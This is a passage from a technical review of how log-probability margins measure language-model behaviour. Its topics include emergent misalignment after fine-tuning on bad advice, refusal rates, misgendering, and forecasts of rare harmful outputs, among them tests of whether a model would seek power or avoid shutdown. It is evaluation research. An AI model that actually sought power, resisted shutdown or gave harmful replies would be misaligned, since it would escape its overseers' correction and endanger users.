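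This extends the margin to more than two answers. Suppose a question has an aligned answer a with a score of 8 and a misaligned answer b with a score of 2. The average is 5, so the weights are +3 and −3, and the weighted sum is

3 × log P(a) − 3 × log P(b) = 3 × [log P(a) − log P(b)],

or three times the margin of the aligned answer over the misaligned one, which has the opposite sign to Nadaf's M. With ten answers, the weights still add up to zero, so anything that raises all the log-probabilities equally has no effect.

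Paulo and colleagues ranked the training examples by comparing each one's gradient with the combined gradient, then tested the ranking by retraining. An OLMo 3 model they had trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the training data hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These effects are modest, but they appear in the retrained models' answers, a test that Nadaf's gradient difference did not pass.

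### A margin near zero in a model that often misbehaves

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used per-token margins instead of summed ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They tested all three models on the same pairs of answers, with both answers in each pair written by the medical model.

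| Measurement | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per-token shift on 50 pairs (nats) | +0.448 | +0.470 | +0.412 |
| Pairs with a positive shift | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Mean per-token margin on nine test pairs (nats) | −0.009 | +0.013 | −0.022 |
| Test pairs with a positive margin | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Misaligned answers written to the nine test prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

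Fine-tuning moved the margin towards the misaligned answer on nearly all 50 pairs. On the nine test prompts, however, the final margins averaged almost zero, while the models wrote misaligned answers about 40% to 50% of the time.

These results are compatible, partly because margins can be negative. A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally predictable per token, so it doesn't imply that the model avoids misaligned answers. The margins also vary a lot around their averages. One prompt had a margin of +0.50 to +0.62 in all three models, and without it the means would be between −0.06 and −0.09.

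The main reason is that a margin between two particular texts depends much more on their wording than on how often the model writes answers of each kind. Suppose a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are misaligned and the rest are aligned. The probability of a specific misaligned answer is p times its probability among misaligned answers, and similarly for an aligned one. The summed margin is therefore

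m = log[p/(1 − p)] + log P(a⁺ | misaligned) − log P(a⁻ | aligned).

If p is 0.4, the first term is −0.41 nats, or −0.004 nats per token for a 100-token answer. If p is 0.01, it is −4.6 nats, or −0.046 per token. If nothing else changed, a model that misbehaves forty times as often would therefore differ by only 0.042 nats per token.

The other two terms depend on how predictable each text is compared with other answers of its kind, and they can be far larger. In the medical model, the margins on the nine prompts ranged from −0.33 to +0.62 nats per token, or from −33 to +62 nats for 100-token answers. The average margin should also be close to zero for this model, because it wrote both answers. If its aligned and misaligned answers are about equally predictable once begun, their per-token scores will be similar no matter how rarely it writes misaligned ones.

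Nadaf's summed margins show the same mismatch. One fine-tuned model had a mean margin of −34.6 nats, yet the judge rated 22.6% of its answers as misaligned. That share accounts for only −1.2 nats of the margin, which leaves about −33 nats for wording and length. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their measure does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers, and they sampled answers separately to estimate this.

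### Comparing the two studies in the same units

Haseeb and Tahir's shifts of 0.41 to 0.47 nats are averages per token, so they look much smaller than Nadaf's full-margin shifts. If both answers in a pair have 100 tokens, the summed shifts are 41 to 47 nats, which multiply the odds by about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Nadaf's model trained on four bad subjects had a full-margin shift of 44.4 nats. With 200-token answers, Haseeb and Tahir's shifts would be 82 to 94 nats, so the conversion shows only that the two studies found effects of roughly similar size.

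Most of a 41-nat shift in the summed margin would have to come from changes in the probabilities the model assigns to particular wordings, not from a change in how often it misbehaves. If fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 1 in 10,000 to 40% but didn't change the distribution of wordings within aligned or misaligned answers, the margin would rise by only 8.8 nats.

Nadaf's benign control fits this explanation. In log-odds, misalignment rates of 1.0% and 26.9% are 3.6 nats apart. The full margins of the benign and bad models differed by 6.3 nats (95% interval 1.3 to 11.3), on top of the 38 nats that benign training produced by itself. Both figures average over many questions, so the comparison is rough, but the part of the shift specific to bad data is about as large as the change in behaviour would predict. Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on benign medical advice,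 but they did not report how far it shifted from the original, so we don't know how much of their 0.41 to 0.47 nats would have come from benign training alone.

Their main experiment produced much smaller shifts. They found three attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, that contributed to misalignment in all three models. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the original model lowered the mean per-token margin on the nine test pairs by 0.057 nats in the medical model, 0.120 in the financial model and 0.100 in the sports model. Over a 100-token answer, these reductions total about 6 to 12 nats.

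They then let the models write answers with five heads replaced in each, including the three shared ones. Misaligned answers fell by 16.0 percentage points in the medical model, 38.2 in the financial model and 30.6 in the third, so the medical model again changed least and the financial model most. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, and the two tests replaced different numbers of heads. But in each model, written misalignment fell more than with any of the ten random sets of heads they tried.

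## Refusals and pronouns: margins checked against generated text

Margins between whole answers poorly predicted how often the fine-tuned models misbehaved. Pronouns and refusals are easier to check because a pronoun is one word and people can usually recognise a refusal quickly. Two studies tested these behaviours both by scoring fixed candidates and by having the models generate text, and the results of the two methods often conflicted.

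### Converting a pronoun test both ways

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, studied misgendering, which means referring to someone with the wrong gendered words. Each test item introduces a person and their pronoun, then tests whether the model uses it. The pronouns were "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

The study used three existing datasets, two of which, MISGENDERED and RUFF, were designed for scoring. One MISGENDERED item gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs and continues, "Reise was very stoic. ___ rarely showed any emotion." The researcher fills the blank with each pronoun in turn, and the model passes if the correct one gives the text the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, which matters because tokenisers often split forms of "xe" into several tokens.

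TANGO is designed for generation. The model continues a short passage about someone, and a program checks the first pronoun in the continuation. If there is no pronoun, the model passes.

Subramonian and colleagues turned scoring items into writing tasks by either cutting the text just before the blank or filling the blank with the correct pronoun, then letting the model continue. The second version tests whether the model keeps using the correct pronoun after seeing it one more time.

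To turn a writing task into a scoring item, the researchers shortened the model's own continuation to contain a single pronoun and tried all four pronouns in that place. For example, after a passage that refers to an actor called Jaime as "they", a small Llama model wrote a sentence beginning "In 2017, she played". The scoring item compares "she played" with "they played" and the other two versions. A program adjusted the verbs where necessary, such as changing "she was" to "they were". The researchers had to discard continuations without a pronoun.

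The six models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral, and each wrote five 50-token continuations per item. Scoring and generation gave conflicting results on 20.2% of items overall and 24.2% of items with "xe".

### High agreement without correlation

Agreement on about four items in five may sound good, but it can arise by chance when a model passes most items under both methods. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 items when scored and 90 when writing, and the two results are unrelated:

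| | Passes when writing | Fails when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Passes when scored | 81 | 9 |
| Fails when scored | 9 | 1 |

The two methods agree on 82 of 100 items, but the scores don't help predict what the model writes. The model fails 10% of the time when writing, whether it passed or failed the scoring test. If the two methods had five of their ten failures on the same items instead of one, agreement would rise only to 90%, but the correlation would rise from 0 to 0.44.

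Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no results. On MISGENDERED, with the text cut before the blank, it ranged from −0.045 to 0.177 across models and pronouns, and all but one value was below 0.08. On RUFF, it reached 0.24. They couldn't calculate it for one combination because Mixtral 8x22B passed every scored "xe" item in MISGENDERED, and the correlation is undefined when one of the results never varies.

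The correlations on TANGO were much higher, from 0.40 to 0.76. But the scoring items came from the model's own continuations, so the margins were not independent of the generated text. The model also generated the rest of each sentence after the pronoun, and that text would tend to favour the same pronoun.

Margins between pronouns may still be informative despite the near-zero correlations. Each comparison used only one of the five continuations, and random variation in sampling weakens any correlation. The researchers also recorded only which pronoun was more probable, so their results can't show whether a larger margin predicts the written pronoun better.

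Measures also conflict on topics other than pronouns. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (Felkner, Lim and May, 2025) found that token-probability scores for anti-LGBTQ+ bias in older models accounted for at most 33% of the variance in scores from a reasoning task about the same stereotypes.

### Where the conflicts come from

Subramonian and colleagues give a short theoretical account of the disagreement. Ignoring the division by length, the scoring test picks the pronoun p* that maximises

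P(p | text before the blank) × P(text after the blank | text before the blank, p).

When the model writes, only the text before the blank can influence its choice. If a pronoun comes next, the probability that the model samples one other than p* is

δ = 1 − P(p* | text before) / Σ P(p | text before),

where the sum runs over the four pronouns in the appropriate grammatical form.

Sampling is one reason the two tests can conflict even when the probabilities behind them are identical. If only two pronouns are plausible and p* leads by 1 nat at the blank, the model will still write the other one 27% of the time. Greedy decoding would remove this source of conflict.

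The other cause is the text after the blank, which the model might never have written. Suppose the correct pronoun is "they", but "she" is more probable at the blank by 1 nat. If the rest of the sentence is 1.5 nats more probable after "they", the complete sentence is 0.5 nats more probable with "they". The model then passes the scoring test, even though it will choose "she" over "they" 73% of the time when it generates text.

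This calculation assumes that the model writes a pronoun straight away, but it can also repeat the person's name, start a new topic or never use a pronoun.

### What people found in the text

Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations from MISGENDERED and RUFF and labelled each one as correct, misgendering or containing no pronoun for the person. Their labels agreed on 96% of the 200 continuations that both read.

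For many of the models, the annotators' labels matched each other more closely than they matched the automatic check. The check looks only at the first pronoun, so it missed cases in which the model began correctly and used a wrong pronoun later. It also flagged pronouns that referred to someone or something else, such as "them" in a sentence about writing things down. Some of the conflicts counted in the 20.2% may therefore be errors in checking the text, and a better check might agree with the scores more or less often.

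The readers also found behaviour that neither method measures. Models often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or an occupation. Llama 3.1 70B did this especially with "xe", although it used the other pronouns correctly. The program counts avoidance as a pass, and the scoring test forces a choice among four pronouns, so it can't detect avoidance. Some models also misgendered people with words other than pronouns, writing that "Elizabeth is a girl" after reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his.

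Subramonian and colleagues recommend matching the test to how the model will be used. Scores suit tests of a system that ranks existing sentences, as some speech recognition software does, and generated text suits tests of a chatbot.

### A model that refuses but favours the complying sentence

Refusals can produce an even sharper conflict. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) studied how running fewer loops affects refusals in the Ouro models. These are looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times. Their full depth is four loops, but whoever runs them can choose fewer to save compute.

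Running fewer loops also changes the length and fluency of written answers, which can mislead a judge. Azizi and colleagues therefore used one test that needs no writing, along with three based on written answers. For each of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, they took a sentence that would begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the task. They subtracted the log-probability of a fixed refusal sentence from that of the compliant sentence, so a positive margin means the compliant sentence was more likely.

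At full depth, Ouro-1.4B gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 89.5% of the harmful prompts. But when it wrote answers to a somewhat larger set of harmful prompts, it refused 88.7% of the time, not counting answers too repetitive to judge. A researcher with only the margins could have concluded that the model complies with most harmful requests.

The complying sentence may have had an advantage because it repeats words from the prompt, which are easy to predict. The refusal sentence was also at a disadvantage because a model can refuse in many other ways.

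### One refusal among many

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful prompt has these probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| Opening of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to" (scored) | 0.06 |
| Other openings that comply | 0.04 |
| "I must decline" (scored) | 0.02 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" | 0.45 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.25 |
| Other refusals | 0.18 |

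The margin between the two scored openings is log(0.06/0.02), or 1.10 nats in favour of complying. But the model refuses 90% of the time. The scored refusal accounts for only 2 of those 90 percentage points because the model words its refusals in many ways. Comparing all complying openings with all refusals gives log(0.10/0.90), or −2.20 nats.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of several wordings, as with different spellings of one answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines the probability of refusal as the sum over a list of openings that includes "I cannot" and "It is not ethical". No entry should be the beginning of another, because a list with both "I cannot" and "I cannot help" would count some replies twice.

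*Steering to Say No* (2026) compares the total probability of refusal-related first tokens, such as "Sorry" and "I", with that of all other first tokens. This comparison covers every possible reply but misclassifies some, since "I" can also begin "I can help with that".

Another option is to score the model's most common refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. To check this score, the researchers generated replies to 11,000 prompts and labelled 3,516 of them as refusals, about 88% of which used that wording. Even so, the AUC was only 0.764 on a sample balanced between refusals and other replies, so a refused prompt scored higher than a non-refused one in about three quarters of random pairs. The score also doesn't compare the refusal with a complying reply.

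Log-probabilities agree better with generated text when the candidates cover nearly everything the model could write. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, models rated statements on a fixed scale and gave almost all the probability to valid ratings. The probability-weighted average rating correlated with the written rating at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and question.

### Level and change

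A margin between two fixed sentences can favour the less common behaviour and still correctly measure how the balance changes. In the invented example, suppose running fewer loops lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, while "Sure, here is how to" keeps its share of complying replies and "I must decline" keeps its share of refusals. The probability of the first rises to 0.24, and that of the second falls to 0.013. The margin rises from 1.10 to 2.89 nats, a shift of 1.79. The log-odds of complying rise by the same amount, from −2.20 to −0.41.

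The margin is 3.3 nats too high both times, so the error cancels in the shift. This depends on each wording's share staying the same. If fewer loops also made "I must decline" six times as common among refusals, the margin would not change, even though the model would comply four times as often.

Azizi and colleagues use the margin to compare depths, not to measure how safe a model is. They point out that comparing two fixed sentences is a different measurement from observing what a model writes, so the results need not match in size.

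The researchers also subtracted the shift on harmless prompts from the shift on harmful ones. If fewer loops make "Sure" more probable on every prompt, that increase should largely cancel. The table compares one loop with four. The control, Qwen3-1.7B, is an ordinary model without loops, so the researchers removed three quarters of its layers instead.

| Model | Shift on harmful prompts, nats (95% interval) | Shift on harmless prompts, nats (95% interval) | Harmful minus harmless (95% interval) |
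|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | +0.166 (0.115 to 0.216) | −0.080 (−0.151 to −0.011) | +0.246 (0.160 to 0.332) |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | +0.440 (0.389 to 0.490) | +0.137 (0.062 to 0.208) | +0.303 (0.214 to 0.391) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | −0.059 (−0.086 to −0.033) | −0.039 (−0.076 to −0.002) | −0.020 (−0.065 to 0.026) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.816 (2.640 to 2.987) | +1.939 (1.704 to 2.173) | +0.877 (0.586 to 1.169) |

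The intervals for the differences are wider because they combine the uncertainty from two separate sets of prompts.

These figures are easy to confuse with changes in the share of prompts that have a positive margin. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, that share rose from 40.5% to 77.0% for harmful prompts and from 76.0% to 78.0% for harmless ones. The first increase is 34.5 percentage points larger than the second, while the 0.303 in the table is in nats.

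As in the grammar tests, the mean margin and the positive fraction can move in opposite directions. In Ouro-1.4B, the mean margin on harmful prompts rose by 0.166 nats, but the positive fraction fell from 89.5% to 87.0%. The complying sentence gained on average but fell behind on a few prompts where its lead had presumably been small.

The written answers make it possible to check whether the shifts were a good guide.

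| Model | Harmful minus harmless margin shift (nats) | Harmful prompts refused, full depth → shallowest | Harmful prompts helped with, full depth → shallowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | +0.246 | 88.7% → 66.4% | 7.9% → 27.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | +0.303 | 87.3% → 30.6% | 3.8% → 62.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | −0.020 | 88.5% → 59.6% | 3.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.877 | 80.3% → 95.3% | 8.9% → 4.7% |

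For the two smaller Ouro models, the margin moved in the same direction as the written answers. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the margin showed no effect, although the model helped with harmful requests almost ten times as often at one loop. Incoherent answers are unlikely to explain this mismatch, because 96% of that model's one-loop answers to harmful prompts were coherent, compared with 58% for Ouro-1.4B and 38% for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Azizi and colleagues rely on the written answers for this model.

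The control also shows that a rising margin can be misleading. Qwen3-1.7B had by far the largest shift towards complying, even after subtracting the shift on harmless prompts, but its written answers to harmful requests became less helpful. With so few layers, the model could no longer answer properly and solved none of the mathematics problems in another test. The log-probability score of its complying sentence fell from −2.83 to −13.17. The margin rose only because the refusal sentence's score fell even further, which can also happen in preference training.

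A change in the margin is therefore more informative than its level, but it still needs checking against the models' written answers. The change is easier to interpret when the two models are similar. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, examines harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. It defines a margin for refusing over helping and compares two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, one by the standard method and one by a modified method. The difference between their average margins isolates the effect of the modification.

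### When a model reasons first

Ouro's two Thinking models normally reason before they answer. The margin test sampled no text, so it placed the complying and refusing sentences directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. This could be one reason the margin did not show the change in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

Reasoning can determine whether a model refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 prompts that were harmful or close to it. For each prompt, each model wrote five pieces of reasoning and then five answers following each one. An automatic evaluator scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. Scores varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning than among all answers to the same prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation was only 0.003 once the reasoning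 was fixed.

For some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether the model complied. The researchers tried several opening sentences on one request about identity theft, using a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The average compliance score over 15 answers was 0.98 with one opening and 0.00 with another that had nearly the same meaning. This is an extreme case, because they had picked prompts on which the reasoning mattered most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

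The content of the reasoning matters, not only its presence. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning of similar length that it had produced for another. The probability of the original answer fell on average in every model tested.

A reasoning model therefore has a different margin for every piece of reasoning it might write. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, distinguish the probability of an answer after one complete piece of reasoning from its probability averaged over all the ways the reasoning might continue. Starting from the prompt alone, the average is

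P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | x, c),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning c. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled continuations from chosen points in the reasoning and counted the answers. The leading answer could change along the way. In one illustration, 12 was the most probable answer early on and 18 later.

The order of averaging matters for sampled reasoning, as it does for a set of prompts. Suppose a model's reasoning is cautious three quarters of the time, and the model then refuses with probability 0.9, a margin of +2.2 nats for refusing. In the remaining quarter, its reasoning favours complying, and it refuses with probability 0.0001, a margin of −9.2 nats. The mean margin is −0.65 nats, which favours complying, but the model refuses 67.5% of the time overall, which corresponds to +0.73 nats. To estimate what the model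 will do, a researcher should average the probabilities over sampled reasoning before converting the result to a margin.

Margins measured after the reasoning also tend to be large whether or not the answer is right. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested models that answer questions about images. The probability of an answer was often among the best indicators of whether it was correct when the models didn't reason first, but it became less reliable when they did, even when accuracy improved. The reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model writes its answer, so the probability mostly reflects whether the answer matches that conclusion. Agreement among ten sampled answers, each with its own reasoning, remained a reliable indicator.

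Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, measured both margins and written answers while changing the reasoning text. They showed each of 16 models an image along with reasoning the model had written about a similar image with a different answer. The margin was the per-token difference in log-probability between the correct answer for the current image and the old answer. Deleting the sentences that contained evidence from the old image raised this margin by an average of 2.01 nats more than deleting the same amount of other text, and raised the share of correct written answers by 43.8 percentage points more.

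The margin shift and the gain in correct written answers were positive in all 16 models, but a larger shift did not always come with a larger gain. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B had the largest margin shift, 3.15 nats per token, and the smallest gain, 25.5 points. Qwen3.5-27B had about half the shift, 1.54 nats, and the largest gain, 58.8 points. Different starting margins may explain part of the mismatch, as with steering.

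## Rare behaviour: reading the extremes

A model that behaves well on average can still fail badly on a few prompts, and a developer whose model answers billions of prompts will see those failures. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of the severity of models' errors, found that open-weight models with matched accuracy differed about tenfold in expected catastrophic errors. The lowest margin in a test set is an unreliable guide to such failures because, like the highest, it depends on how many prompts the researcher tried and can come from a single badly built pair.

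### The minimum falls as the test set grows

Suppose the margins for a harmless reply over a harmful one follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 nats and a standard deviation of 3. Zero is 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so about 4.8% of margins are negative. That share doesn't depend on the number of prompts, but the minimum tends to fall as prompts are added, because each one is another chance of a lower margin.

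The table also gives the minimum for a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution has a heavier tail, so values far from the mean are more common.

| Prompts | Expected minimum, normal (nats) | Expected minimum, Laplace (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 1,000 | −4.7 | −9.4 |
| 10,000 | −6.6 | −14.3 |
| 1,000,000 | −9.6 | −24.1 |

In the Laplace case 4.7% of margins are negative, so the mean, standard deviation and positive fraction barely distinguish it from the normal case. But at the expected minimum margin among 10,000 prompts, the odds in favour of the harmful reply are about 700 to 1 in the normal case and 1.6 million to 1 in the Laplace case.

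Tails can be much heavier than this. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 draws from each of two distributions. The normal draws covered a range of less than 10, while those from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution included values around 400.

Two models with identical distributions will appear to differ if one is tested on 100 prompts and the other on 10,000, so minima are comparable only when the models answer the same prompts. Even then they are noisy: in the normal example, 95% of test sets with 10,000 prompts would have a minimum between −8.7 and −5.1 nats. The bootstrap doesn't help, because no resample can contain a margin lower than the original minimum. A low percentile, such as the first, is steadier and worth reporting next to the minimum. In the normal example, the first percentile is −2.0 nats at any sample size.

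### Extrapolating from the mean and spread

A possible way to estimate how often rare cases occur is to fit a normal curve to the margins and read the frequency off its tail. Wu and Hilton (2025) tested this on three small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They recorded the target token's logit minus the highest logit, which is zero when the target is the model's top choice. They used targets that came top on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, having measured these frequencies on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

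The normal curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token, even after its formula was tuned to the data. Methods that searched for inputs likely to trigger the token did best. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that for the rarest outputs, search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is zero.

Measuring how heavy a tail is takes many prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of text written by four open models and estimated the tail index, which is zero for a tail that decays exponentially and positive for a heavier one. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot estimate used only the 100 most toxic replies, and Zhou calculates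 that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 such extreme replies per condition.

The index also depends on the scale. When Zhou used toxicity probabilities, the index was 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested a very heavy tail even though probabilities cannot exceed 1. After conversion to log-odds, it was between −0.18 and 0. Margins are already on a log scale, so they avoid this artefact, but estimating the index still requires a large sample.

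### What to inspect when an extreme appears

If the margins follow the normal distribution above, a value of −14 nats should occur about once in 8 billion prompts. Finding one among 10,000 means the tail is heavier than normal or something is wrong with the pair.

Swapped labels alone could produce a very low minimum. If someone has exchanged the harmless and harmful replies in 2% of the 10,000 pairs, those 200 margins centre on −5 nats instead of +5. The expected minimum then drops from −6.6 to about −13 nats, while the mean drops only from 5.0 to 4.8. Reading the two replies in a pair is usually enough to catch a swap.

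Listing the log-probability of each token helps identify other faults. If the deficit builds up gradually over a reply that is much longer than its partner, length is the likely cause, and the per-token margin will be far less extreme. If one token accounts for most of the deficit, the cause is usually local, such as a rare name or a misspelling. It could also be a tokenisation fault. For example, a prompt that ends in a stray space can force the reply to begin with a token that the model hardly ever uses there.

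The researcher can also score the same prompt with a differently worded pair of replies. If the margin returns to about average, the extreme came from the wording, not the prompt. Some movement towards the average is normal in any case, because the researcher picked the prompt for its extreme margin, and chance probably contributed to it.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer usually wants to know something that no test set contains, namely how bad the worst prompt will be among the far larger number that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast it. They work with a probability and not a margin. The elicitation probability p of a prompt is the probability that a reply sampled from the model shows the behaviour in question. They convert it to an elicitation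 score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37.

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores among the m prompts in the evaluation set. The highest score stands for a share of about 1/(m + 1) of all prompts, the next for 2/(m + 1), and so on. Jones and colleagues then fit a straight line by least squares:

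log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the top score among n prompts, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. They expect a straight line because, according to extreme value theory, the maxima of many different distributions approach the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this plot.

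Here is an invented case with 1,000 evaluation prompts, where the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in prompts.

| Highest among | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | −3.0 | 0.000000002 |
| 1,000 prompts | −2.5 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 prompts | −2.0 | 0.0006 |
| 100,000 prompts | −1.5 | 0.011 |

The ten highest scores cover only the range of the top two rows, and the other rows are extrapolations. The worst prompt in the evaluation set would produce the behaviour about five times in a million replies. Among 100,000 prompts, the forecast is that one will produce it about once in 90 replies.

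### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly took p to be the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful answer, or of a key word in it. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts and was checked against a set of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation was 900-fold. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

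The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, so it relied on their mean and spread. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

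The line was clearly better, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. It underestimated the figure for the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Errors were smaller where the probabilities were larger. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 system prompts giving it different roles. Forecasts of the highest probability it would give the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A developer most needs a forecast when no evaluation prompt has pushed that probability above one half, and on those questions the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline.

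### The weakness of ten points

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the evaluation set. In the invented example, a slope one third too shallow or too steep would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.1% to 0.2% or 4%.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this noise from two other sources of error. The tail may curve, so that the line overshoots or undershoots, or the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. In one of the paper's experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a set of 44 prompts would contain none about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. If scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about scores on the rare kind, no formula applied to the ordinary scores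 can fix the forecast.

They also tried the method on real messages to chatbots that a moderation system had marked as toxic, using the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246. This was a harsh test because the forecasts came from only 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used.

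They also scored almost 200,000 chatbot replies with a small Qwen model and tried to forecast the scores of the least probable ones. Even with 25,000 replies to learn from, the range containing the middle 80% of forecast errors for summed log-probabilities was 2,900 to 4,200 nats wide, depending on the run. These forecasts were for single replies rather than margins, but a summed margin between two long replies is the difference between two such scores.

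Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model, rather than change the forecaster, until the line predicts the model's worst cases well. In a game where users try to extract a password, the fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60.

### Estimating the probability itself

Most other work on tail risk in 2026 tries to measure small probabilities with less compute. The simplest approach, used in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), is to have a new model continue users' past conversations and count the bad replies. Counting fails when the behaviour is too rare to appear in the replies.

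Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful replies. They steer a copy of the model until it often gives such replies, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose half of the copy's replies are harmful and each of those is 5,000 times less probable under the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The weights are computed by teacher forcing, as margins are, but each weight compares the same text under two models.

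This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Results from Llama 3.1 8B show why such estimates are needed. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests under greedy decoding, but when 10,000 replies were sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

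Small changes in wording often moved the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training, and for one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 the estimate went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Only the higher figure is large enough to confirm by direct sampling. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests also predicted the worst case in the other 70% well, but this was a fairly easy test because the random split could put versions of the same request on both sides.

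Other methods avoid a steered copy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift computation to partial replies that seem likely to end in the rare event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the text of the replies, so they could test closed models. They estimated that replies would reach 20,000 tokens or more on 1.3% of their artificial prompts for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the four cases they checked, the average estimate agreed with direct sampling. But generating the prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some results by up to a hundredfold, so the figures depend on the prompts as well as the model. Eshra and colleagues do not present them as rates for ordinary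 use.

### Why a margin cannot replace the probability

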